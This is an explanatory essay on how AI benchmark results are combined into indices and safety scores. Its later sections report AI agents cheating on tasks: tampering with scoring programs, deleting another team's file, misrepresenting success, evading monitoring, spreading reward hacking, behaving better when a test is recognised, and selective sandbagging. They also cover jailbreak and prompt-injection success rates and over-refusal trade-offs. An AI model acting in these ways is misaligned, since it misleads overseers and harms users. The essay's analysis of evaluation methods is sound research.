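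This happens because a steep curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so even a few failures there force the fit to be shallower. A shallower curve also falls more slowly on long tasks, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the model's results were better and the curve could be steeper, which shortened the 50% horizon but almost doubled the 80% horizon, to over 2 hours.

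METR tried several other ways of fitting the curve. The one that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit gave every model the same slope, which suggests that some of the differences in slope between models are noise. A common slope also removes the inconsistencies. The 80% horizon becomes the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, so the two can't rank models differently. The best-fitting h becomes the value at which the curve's predicted successes add up to the model's actual successes, after METR's weighting, which reduces the influence of groups of similar tasks. Each additional success therefore lengthens the horizon, and models tested on the same tasks are ranked by their weighted accuracy.

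The common-slope version ranks models by a scoring rule. This supports a complaint in *How to game the METR plot* that the horizon may add little information beyond a benchmark's accuracy. The complaint is nearly right about the order of the models, since anything the horizon adds to weighted accuracy comes from the slopes. But the horizon also converts accuracy into hours of human work, which a reader can understand without knowing how hard the tasks are.

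A model's time horizon depends on the tasks used to estimate it. When METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The seven models for which METR listed both an old and a new estimate stayed in the same order, but the gaps between them changed a great deal. For example, one version of GPT-4 had a horizon about 60% longer than another's on the old tasks, but only about 3% longer on the new ones.

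The estimates become less certain as models approach the longest tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Excluding the public tasks lowered the estimate to about 7 hours, mainly because Opus 4.6 did very well on a few public AI research tasks. In May 2026 METR warned that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable with the tasks it then had. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models' capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

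The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizon of any one model. In January METR estimated that horizons doubled about every 131 days for models released since 2023. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. Accounting for failed human attempts lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%, but every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time, but one that grows with task length would, and the public data can't rule out such an error. For example, if METR's most skilled testers worked on the hardest tasks, those tasks would seem shorter than they are for a typical expert, and the true doubling time could differ from the estimate.

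## What is lost when different tasks and benchmarks are combined into one index?

METR can put all its tasks on one scale because it measures each in hours of human work. Most benchmarks don't share a unit. One reports the percentage of questions answered correctly, another a chess-style rating, and another the size of a forecasting error, where lower is better. Anyone who combines them must decide how to convert the results to one scale (normalisation), how much each should count (weighting), and how far a high score in one area can make up for a low one in another (compensation).

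Normalisation can unintentionally change how much each benchmark counts. Suppose an index gives equal weight to two benchmarks, and models score from 20% to 80% on the first but only from 48% to 52% on the second. The first can separate two models by up to 30 index points and the second by up to 2, so the first determines nearly the whole ranking. Rescaling each benchmark so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 100 would even out their influence, but a one-point difference on the second benchmark, which may be luck, would then become 25 points on the new scale. Every model's score could also change when a new best or worst model appeared, much as with mean win rate.

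### Averages that allow more or less compensation

The table shows two invented models with scores for knowledge, coding, reasoning and memory. The geometric mean of four scores is the fourth root of their product.

| | Scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even model | 60, 60, 60, 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Uneven model | 90, 90, 50, 10 | 60 | 45 | 10 |
| Uneven model, knowledge up by 10 | 100, 90, 50, 10 | 62.5 | 46 | 10 |
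| Uneven model, memory up by 10 | 90, 90, 50, 20 | 62.5 | 53 | 20 |

With the arithmetic mean, a ten-point gain raises the index by the same amount on any benchmark. With the geometric mean, equal percentage changes have the same effect, so doubling the memory score from 10 to 20 would make up for halving the knowledge score from 90 to 45. If the index is the lowest score, higher scores on other benchmarks can't make up for it.

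The right mean depends on how people use the abilities. If each job needs only one of the four and the four kinds of job are equally common, the arithmetic mean gives the share of jobs the model will complete. But if every job needs all four in turn, and the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance of finishing is the product of the scores, which is 13% for the even model and 4% for the uneven one. The geometric mean ranks models in the same order as this product. It is also as consistent as the arithmetic mean, because it ranks models by the sum of the logarithms of their scores, which is a scoring rule.

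In *MLS-Bench*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026) use both arithmetic and geometric means. They ask AI agents to invent better machine-learning methods, and they test each method in at least three settings, such as different datasets. On each measure, the worst human-designed method they include scores 0 and the best scores 0.5. They take the arithmetic mean of the measures within each setting, then the geometric mean across settings. A method that scores 0.5, 0.5 and 0.05 in three settings gets 0.23 overall, while an arithmetic mean would give 0.35. The lower score suits their purpose because they want general improvements, not methods that work on only some datasets.

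### The AGI Score and its critics

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed the AGI Score in 2025 to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they describe as AI with at least the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The score is based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which most modern IQ tests follow. It is the arithmetic mean of a model's scores on ten abilities, which are general knowledge, literacy, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed. GPT-4 scored 27%. GPT-5 scored 58%, despite getting 0% for long-term memory storage, the ability to retain new information.

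Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system with no such memory can't be called general, however good it is at mathematics. His alternative uses a family of averages

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

where the s's are the ten scores and p controls how much compensation is allowed. At p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean, and as p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalises gaps even more. Fourati's coherence score is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1.

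| | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (the AGI Score) | 27% | 58% |
| M(0.5) | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 0% |
| Coherence score | 7% | 24% |

GPT-5's geometric mean should be zero because one of its ten scores is zero. It is 16% only because Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. If he had used one billionth, it would be about 8%. If GPT-5 had scored 1% for memory storage, a difference no user would notice, its geometric mean would have been about 40%. The coherence score averages over these values, so it also depends on the replacement for zero. The arithmetic mean understates the importance of a missing ability, but Fourati's alternative is extremely sensitive to whether the ability is completely or almost completely missing.

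Fourati argues that human abilities depend on one another, since people with weak working memory, for example, tend to reason less well. This may not be true of AI. GPT-5 had no measurable memory storage, yet its other nine abilities averaged 64%, so the lack of storage evidently didn't limit most of them. It would still matter in a job where the model has to remember last week's instructions.

He also points out that the coherence scores are close to results on hard reasoning tests. GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, depending on the model version, and GPT-4 scored about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. The similarity is weak support, because a test's makers can raise or lower every model's percentage by choosing easier or harder items.

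There seem to be no published AGI Scores for models newer than GPT-5. Fourati also applied his measure to four other models, including the slightly newer GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, but he used 17 benchmarks instead of the ten abilities. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) assesses GPT-6 Astra against several proposed tests of general intelligence. On ARC-AGI-3, where an agent has to work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its reasoning between requests. Anyone who calculates an AGI Score for Astra will have to decide whether such adapters count as part of the model, and under the geometric mean that decision could change the total a great deal even if it affects only one ability.

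### When one task supplies most of the gain

On a benchmark of N right-or-wrong items, each item can add only 1/N to a model's accuracy, but some benchmarks score improvement, which may have no upper limit. Their scores can therefore be skewed, as citation counts are. If nine tasks improve by 5% and a tenth by 500%, the mean improvement is 54.5% and the median is 5%. Only one task in ten reaches the mean, whereas roughly 30% of papers reach their journal's average. The geometric mean of the ten growth factors (1.05 nine times and 6 once) gives an improvement of 25%.

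The 54.5% mean would matter to a company if each task had been earning it $100 a day, because its total daily earnings would rise from $1,000 to $1,545. The mean becomes misleading when the tasks have different units and nobody can say what a 5% gain on one is worth compared with a 5% gain on another.

Kampa, Deuser and colleagues (2026), in *1GC-7RC*, average improvements of this second kind. They gave AI agents seven machine-learning tasks, each with a simple baseline program to improve on, and defined the aggregate score as the mean percentage improvement over the baselines. Claude Opus 4.7 came first with 30.2%. Its gains on the individual tasks were:

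| Task | Baseline | Opus 4.7 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification (accuracy) | 0.343 | 0.690 | 101% |
| Language modelling (error, lower is better) | 3.438 | 2.086 | 39% |
| Image segmentation (overlap) | 0.660 | 0.807 | 22% |
| Tabular prediction (accuracy) | 0.806 | 0.970 | 20% |
| Text classification (accuracy) | 0.793 | 0.921 | 16% |
| Molecule classification (ranking quality) | 0.706 | 0.775 | 10% |
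| Time-series forecasting (error, lower is better) | 0.384 | 0.376 | 2% |

Image classification supplies 48% of the total, mainly because its baseline is so weak. A perfect model would improve on the tabular baseline by 24% and on the image baseline by 192%. Measuring the share of errors removed would reverse the order of these two tasks, since Opus 4.7 removed 85% of the baseline's errors in tabular prediction and 53% in image classification.

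Without image classification, Opus 4.7 would still lead, but GPT 5.5 would move narrowly ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 into second place. That gap is so small that it could be luck. Kampa and colleagues limit the influence of lucky runs by calculating the aggregate from each agent's average over five runs rather than its best run.

Another flaw of averaging ratios to a baseline is that the choice of baseline can change which model looks better. Suppose Model A scores 10 and 40 on two tasks, and Model B scores 20 on both. With B as the baseline, A's ratios are 0.5 and 2, which average 1.25, so A looks 25% better. With A as the baseline, B's ratios are 2 and 0.5, so B looks 25% better. The geometric mean of the ratios is 1 with either baseline, so the models tie.

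Even when results are on a sensible common scale, the formula that combines them can give too much credit to a few of them. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 40 past contests from the programming site AtCoder. The problems, such as planning delivery routes, have no known best solution, so contestants can keep improving their scores. To make contests comparable, a formula turns each contestant's rank into a performance figure, usually between 0 and 3,500. AtCoder then combines each person's figures into a rating, which it designed partly to encourage high-risk strategies.

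| | Average performance | Share of contests with at least 1,600 | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human contestant | 1,260 | 23.8% | 1,414 |
| o3-high | 1,044 | 5% | 1,456 |
| o4-mini-high | 841 | 0% | 1,194 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 832 | 5% | 1,373 |

By rating, o3-high was slightly better than the average human contestant, but its average performance was 216 points lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well on average as o4-mini-high, yet its rating was 179 points higher. Gemini had reached 1,600 in two of the 40 contests, which o4-mini-high never did. Imajuku and colleagues warn that a single exceptional result can inflate an AI system's rating, and they strongly recommend using average performance instead. The rating's incentives make sense for people, who choose which contests to enter, but every model is tested on the same 40 problems.

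### How the Artificial Analysis index is built now

Version 5 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, launched in October 2026, is an arithmetic mean with fixed weights. Artificial Analysis (2026) listed the leading model on each of the nine benchmarks at launch:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight | Leading model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Business projects | 15% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,812 (rating) |
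| AutomationBench-AA | Office workflows | 5% | Gemini 4 Argon | 78% |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | 5% | Muse Wonder Full | 33% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real software | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 | 46% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line tasks | 10% | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 67% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research workflows | 15% | GPT-6 Astra | 63% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics | 10% | GPT-6 Astra | 72% |
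| AA-Omniscience | Factual knowledge and avoiding false answers | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 | 48 (own scale) |
| HLE-Diamond | Difficult expert questions | 10% | Claude Opus 5.5 | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 led the index with 58, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57, but six models led at least one benchmark. Although Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind Opus 5.5 overall, it had the best result on Terminal-Bench 4.0. A team choosing a model for command-line work by index score could easily overlook Kimi.

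The stated weights alone don't show how much each benchmark affects a comparison between two models, because the effect also depends on how far apart their scores are. Opus 5.5 scored 26 points higher on the index than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scored 32. FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science each have a weight of 15%. The models are 18 percentage points apart on FrontierCode (46% against 28%), which adds 2.7 points to the index difference. They are 46 percentage points apart on Terminal-Bench-Science (59% against 13%), which adds 6.9.

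Converting AA-Briefcase ratings to a score between 0 and 1 also sets an exchange rate between this benchmark and the others. An extra 100 rating points add 0.75 index points, the same as passing about five more of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0. No rate is obviously correct. But Artificial Analysis does keep scores from shifting when a new model arrives, by using a fixed range of ratings and freezing each model's rating when the model joins the index.

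In the index, a high score on one benchmark can offset a low score on another, but some of the benchmarks allow little or no offsetting within a task. In FrontierCode, an attempt that fails any essential check gets zero. GDP.pdf has 100 tasks and 1,275 criteria in total, or about 13 per task, and an answer counts only if it meets every criterion for its task. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, would pass about a third of the tasks. Muse Wonder Full, which has the leading score of 33%, may therefore have met most of the criteria.

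The index changes often because benchmarks stop being useful once the best models all do well on them. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the instruction-following test IFBench for this reason. In September, it removed GPQA Diamond. Artificial Analysis (2026) said it had held back updates to keep the index stable during major model launches, but the best models were now improving too fast to wait. It also gave more weight to private test sets, which developers can't easily train on.

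These changes make scores from different versions hard to compare. According to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*, the top score fell from 73 to 50 with version 4.0. The gap between the leader and the best open-weights model (one that anyone can download now or soon) was 3 points in version 4.3 and 12 in version 5. Part of that increase comes from the change in tests, so it doesn't mean that open models suddenly fell behind. For this reason, Sebastian Raschka keeps the two versions' scores separate in his gallery.

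Artificial Analysis acknowledges that the index may not suit every use, but calls it "a more useful synthesis comparison between language models than any other metric". The company doesn't prove this, but it tests every model under the same conditions, which a buyer could hardly do alone. A single number also makes it easy to compare quality with price. At maximum effort, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 and costs $10.04 per task, while GPT-6.1 Sol scores 55 and costs $1.27. At low effort, Opus 5.5 costs $0.98 but scores only 35. Many buyers would choose Sol after seeing these figures, and nine separate comparisons would make the trade-off harder to see.

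### The index and routine business tasks

The ranking is less useful to a buyer whose work is unlike the benchmarks. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025) compares an older version of the index with the Kamiwaza Agentic Merit Index (KAMI), a test of routine office work. Models must organise files, find information in text, and extract business figures from spreadsheet-style CSV files and databases. KAMI has 19 question templates, each with 30 random variations, and most models took the whole test eight times.

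Both indices ranked a large version of Qwen3 first, with 88% on KAMI, and Llama 3.1 8B last, with 10.5%, but their rankings of several models in between differed. Claude 3.5 Haiku was second from the bottom on the Artificial Analysis index but near the top on KAMI, with 75.8%. Llama 3.1 70B was also near the bottom on the Artificial Analysis index but scored 73.4% on KAMI.

Roig works for Kamiwaza, which sells AI software to businesses, and he highlights the mismatches without giving a correlation for the whole list. All but one of the models had open weights, so the study can't show how well the index ranked the leading commercial ones. The index also had different contents then, including competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. It has since moved towards office work and tool use, which may have reduced the mismatch. But its makers still remove tests that no longer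 separate the best models, and many routine jobs are easy enough that tests of them would be removed.

Different weights can help some buyers. Artificial Analysis also publishes indices for particular professions, with weights based on how often each ability appears in real tasks. Its finance and accounting index, for example, gives 30% of the weight to AA-Briefcase and 25% to business knowledge.

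Even in KAMI, an index made for routine office work, strong results on some tasks can offset failure on others. Qwen3 14B scored 58.7% with its reasoning mode off. It succeeded in 98% of its attempts at the file-handling tasks, but in only one of 720 attempts at the CSV tasks. With reasoning on, its overall score rose to 69.1% and it could do many of the CSV tasks, but its success rate on one of the two file-handling templates fell from 96% to 60%. A company that wanted the model only for organising files would therefore have done better with the lower-scoring version.

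## Does averaging hide more in safety scores?

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in every 10,000 uses. Its safety score is 99.99%, but with a million uses a day it gives about 100 harmful answers a day. That number can be calculated from the average, so averages are still useful for safety. However, a small test can give a poor estimate of the average, and the average leaves out how serious each failure is and what happens when someone repeats a query.

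### When the true average is enough

Two invented models, Spread and Concentrated, both fail once in 10,000 uses on average. Spread has the same 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each time, whatever the query. Concentrated always fails on one query in 10,000 and never on the others. They resemble Steady and Split, except that the events are much rarer.

If users pick queries independently from the same large population and try each one once, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is

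1 − (1 − r)^n

where r is the true average failure rate. For both models this is about 10% for 1,000 uses, 63% for 10,000 and practically 100% for a million. The formula contains nothing about how the failures are spread, so Spread and Concentrated are equally risky here.

The spread does matter for a fixed list of queries, such as 10,000 standard letters that a company processes once each. The chance of at least one failure is then

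1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

where pᵢ is the probability of failure on query i. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the aggregate risk. If the list contains exactly one query on which Concentrated fails, a failure is certain, compared with 63% for Spread. Both models still average one failure per run through the list.

Both formulas assume that one failure doesn't make another more likely, which can be false when AI agents see each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) found that agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A cheating rate measured on agents working alone could greatly underestimate cheating in such a network.

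### What a small test misses

A test of 1,000 random queries, each tried once, finds no failures in Spread or Concentrated 90% of the time. Otherwise it usually finds one, which gives an estimated failure rate of 1 in 1,000, ten times too high. Even with no failures in 1,000 trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. The evaluator would need about 30,000 queries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

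The two models are equally hard to test until the evaluator runs the same 1,000 queries 100 times each. Spread fails about ten times in the 100,000 trials, which is enough for a rough estimate of its failure rate. Concentrated still has a 90% chance of showing no failures, because repeating a safe query can't reveal a dangerous one. Similarly, a small sample of papers from *CA: A Cancer Journal for Clinicians* would probably miss the one paper that supplied more than a quarter of the journal's average.

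More queries don't help if the test leaves out the kind of situation where the model fails. After Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The company has since added tests of this behaviour, including a misconfigured security exercise with no legitimate solution.

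Records of real use avoid some of this problem. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In about 2% of them an agent seriously misrepresented its success, and in about 2% it seriously evaded monitoring. At a rate of 2%, a random sample of 100 sessions would have an 87% chance of including at least one case of a given kind. The sessions came from a public dataset and from coding work at Zhang's organisation, Transluce, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

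### Forecasting from near misses

Jones and colleagues tried to predict failures too rare to appear in a small test. For each test query, they measured the probability that the model's output shows the unwanted behaviour, even when that probability is tiny. These probabilities show which queries came closest to producing a harmful output, even if none did. The highest probability rises with the number of queries, because a larger set is more likely to include an unusually dangerous one. The researchers extrapolated this rise to larger sets.

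Let Q(n) be the failure probability that only the most dangerous 1/n of queries reach. The forecast assumes that, for large n,

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−s)

where C and s are positive constants. In the invented example below, every tenfold increase in queries halves the logarithm.

| Number of queries | Failure probability of the most dangerous one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
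| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

An evaluator who tried 1,000 such queries once each would almost certainly not see the behaviour. But 100,000 such queries would probably include one that produces it about a tenth of the time.

Jones and colleagues estimate C and s from only the ten highest probabilities in the test. They convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the share of queries with higher scores. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, predicts such a line for many but not all distributions. They compare this tail fit with a log-normal forecast, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries and therefore depends on their mean and standard deviation.

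Their main experiments concerned harmful information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast what would happen with 10,000 or more. The table converts their average errors from a logarithmic scale into factors. A factor of 47 means the forecast was typically 47 times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Error of the tail fit | Error of the log-normal forecast |
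|---|---|---|
| Highest failure probability of any query | 47 times | 235 times |
| Share of queries above a chosen failure probability | 6 times | 4,500 times |
| Chance of at least one failure, one try per query | 19 times | 330 times |

The ten most dangerous queries therefore predicted rare failures much better than a summary of all the queries. But an error of a factor of 47 is still large, and it comes mainly from a minority of very bad forecasts. The tail fit was within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so the remaining forecasts must have missed by more than a thousandfold on average. The tail fit underestimated the highest probability in 34% of cases, against 72% for the log-normal forecast. This is an advantage for developers, who would rather overestimate a risk than underestimate it.

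Part of the error comes from luck in which queries are chosen for the test set. When Jones and colleagues averaged the forecasts from many random test sets, the tail fit's error in forecasting the share of dangerous queries fell from a factor of 6 to about 2.4. A developer with only one small test set can't average forecasts this way.

The forecasts were more accurate in tests where models chose between a harmless option and one that would, for instance, increase their own power. Jones and colleagues varied the role the model was told to play and forecast how likely it was to choose the bad option in the worst role. The tail fit was typically off by a factor of about 1.15, and the log-normal forecast by about 1.3. These errors grew to about 1.5 and 1.9 when the model's probability of choosing the bad option was below 50% in every role tested.

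Jones and colleagues studied deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test, while popular models process billions of queries a day. They also assumed that users send the same kinds of query as the evaluator, although attackers adapt to the model. Most of their results on harmful information concern the probability of one specific answer, which takes less computation to calculate than the probability of any harmful answer. In a smaller check that accepted a wider range of answers, their predictions of whether the highest probability would exceed 50% were correct three quarters of the time.

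The method also depends on near misses. If Concentrated's failure probability is exactly zero on every test query, the method has no rise to extrapolate.

### Repeated attempts

Even someone who knew the true average exactly couldn't tell from it what happens when people repeat a query.

| | Spread | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Failure on one try at a random query | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| At least one failure in 10,000 tries at the same random query | 63% | 0.01% |
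| Failure on one more try at a query that has just failed | 0.01% | 100% |

If an attacker keeps retrying one query, failures spread across many queries are more dangerous than failures concentrated in a few. Concentrated failures are more dangerous if attackers share what works, because anyone can reuse a query once somebody has found it.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, an AI security company's public record of safety tests, includes a November 2026 contest in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models to try to make them misbehave. About 2.8% of the messages worked, but all 157,308 successes came from 1,179 people, roughly a quarter of the participants. If every message had had an independent 2.8% chance of working, almost anyone who sent a few hundred would have succeeded at least once. Participants sent more than 1,200 each on average, although some probably sent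 only a few. The 2.8% is therefore a poor estimate of how likely a particular attacker is to succeed.

The tracker accounts for repeated attempts better in its test of indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. It reports the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks succeeds. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), that chance was 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon. If all the attacks had the same independent chance of success, Nemotron's figure would correspond to about 17% per attack. For a company whose agent reads thousands of untrusted web pages, the 94.3% is more useful than the per-attack figure.

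### Mild and severe failures

Real harm has no upper limit and can be as skewed as citation counts, but a benchmark that marks each run as safe or unsafe counts a disastrous failure the same as a trivial one.

*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, sorts 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents by severity. The table includes an invented amount of harm for each severity level and leaves out 27 reports that have no rating.

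| Severity | Reports | Share of all reports | Harm per report (invented) | Share of total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 1,468 | 41% | 0 | 0% |
| Minor | 1,373 | 38% | 1 | 7% |
| Significant | 618 | 17% | 10 | 31% |
| Severe | 121 | 3% | 100 | 62% |

With these weights, 3% of the reports account for 62% of the harm, so a developer could halve the number of reports and hardly reduce the harm. With weights of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the severe reports would account for only 12%. Choosing weights is a value judgement, and so is counting every report equally. The reports are unverified and an AI model assigned the labels, so these shares may differ from those among all incidents.

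A count of mild failures can still be useful if the same tendency also causes serious ones. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes this argument about cheating. InternetUA mentions a supporting Anthropic study from August in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. The rate of mild cheating is therefore a reasonable warning sign, but it doesn't measure the rate of serious failures.

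### Do safety benchmarks measure one thing?

Averaging several safety benchmarks makes most sense if they measure roughly the same thing. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether this holds for eight benchmarks, using 192 models. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark with an item response model, which also estimates how difficult the questions are. They then applied factor analysis to the 134 models with complete results, to look for a few underlying abilities that could explain the correlations between benchmarks.

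A single underlying ability explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69% and three 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose three, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness was almost uncorrelated with truthfulness (0.01) but moderately correlated with contextual harm (0.65).

The clearest finding is a trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Models that did well on HarmBench also tended to do well on SORRY-Bench, with a correlation of 0.89; both benchmarks reward refusing harmful requests. Scores on each had a correlation of about −0.7 with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. Many models apparently score well on the first two partly by refusing harmless requests too.

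An average safety score can rise when a model becomes more cautious, even if the model gets no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Three of the benchmarks in this group reward refusal and one rewards answering. If a more cautious model gains ten points on each of the three and loses ten on the other, its average rises by five points. If three of the benchmarks tested over-refusal and one tested harmful requests, the same change would lower the average by five points.

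The evidence for exactly three abilities is weaker. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they can't cleanly decide between two and three, and one of their statistical checks favoured two. The contextual harm ability rests on only two benchmarks, AdvBench and Health-ORSC. Their scores may move together partly because they are the only two marked by matching text, while the other six use trained models as judges. The truthfulness ability also rests on two benchmarks, and one of them, Do-Not-Answer, is supposed to test refusal of harmful requests.

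A gain on one safety benchmark can directly cause a loss on another. This trade-off doesn't depend on the number of abilities, and it is a reason to distrust averages more in safety than in capability, where models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others.

### A cheating rate over 25 scenarios

Gray Swan's tracker also ranks 20 models by how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program and overstepping the limits of a task. One agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

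| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Readers can learn more from the high rates than from the low ones. To reach 62.8%, Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios, so the problem isn't confined to a few unusual tasks. A rate of 4.1% could mean that a model cheats about 4% of the time in every scenario, or that it cheats every time in one and almost never in the rest. A company could avoid one bad type of task, but it would have to monitor a model that occasionally cheats at everything. Faisal notes that Gray Swan publishes the results for each environment, so readers can check.

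The order of the best models is also uncertain. The margin of error for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and a different selection of scenarios could change the order. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 are tied in Gray Swan's test, but *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports early results from another cheating benchmark, on which Fable cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus in about 30%. Fable's 10% came mostly from two environments, and its rate was about zero in almost all the others.

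A low cheating rate is weak evidence about how a model handles other hazards. The Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, much more often than the best OpenAI and Anthropic models, but two of them had the best results on prompt injection. A buyer whose agent reads untrusted web pages might reasonably choose one of those two, and an average over both hazards could hide the reason for that choice.

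Cheating rates from different tests are hard to compare because evaluators divide by different totals. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. When the models weren't told not to cheat, they passed 41.5% of runs on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Cheated passes were therefore about 15% of all runs and 37% of passes. Earlier audits of a cybersecurity benchmark had found cheating in 0.3% of all logs and 3.4% of successful runs. The choice of total can't explain the whole gap between those audits and Kouremetis's results. Differences in the models and in the thoroughness of the audits may explain much of the rest.

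Counting the models that ever cheated is even less informative. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated at least once. But a model that cheats in 1% of runs has a 99% chance of cheating at least once in 500 runs, so with enough runs nearly every model would be counted.

### Models that behave differently in tests

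A safety score can also depend on whether the model recognises the test. peralice took one environment that offered an obvious chance to cheat and added a line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed (57% to 53%). The result comes from one environment and a few days' work, and peralice calls it tentative. If it holds more widely, a test that Fable 5.2 recognises would underestimate how often it cheats in real use, however many scenarios the test has.

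Results on individual items can sometimes expose such behaviour when the average looks normal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to be as cautious as possible during a safety test, some on every item and others only in their weakest category or after a trigger phrase. The selective versions changed the models' estimated ability only slightly, but they produced unlikely patterns, such as failing easy items while passing hard ones. A statistical check for these patterns caught 90% of the weakest-category runs and 97% of the trigger-phrase runs.

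The check caught only 35% of the models that were cautious throughout, because their results looked like those of a model that is simply safer. Also comparing each model with its earlier results raised detection to 94–97% for every version.

The pattern check also wrongly flags 10% of honest models. If one model in 100 were selectively cautious and the check caught 90% of such models, only about one in 12 flagged models would be selectively cautious. A model that had learned during training to behave differently in tests might also be harder to catch than the models in this experiment, which were following explicit instructions.

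## When is one number enough?

The check for selective caution relies on honest models passing most easy items and failing more of the hard ones. When results follow this pattern closely, the details that an aggregate score leaves out are mostly luck, and a reader who considers them may judge the model less accurately than one who looks only at the score. Bibliometricians defend the journal average in a similar way.

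### When an average beats an individual result

Critics of the impact factor often argue that citations within a journal are too skewed for the average to be informative about a particular article. This argument appears in the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment, a widely supported statement on the use of metrics. Waltman and Traag (2017) reply in *Use of the journal impact factor for assessing individual articles* that skew alone doesn't justify this conclusion. An assessor wants to know an article's value, which nobody can observe directly, and its citation count is only a noisy sign of that value.

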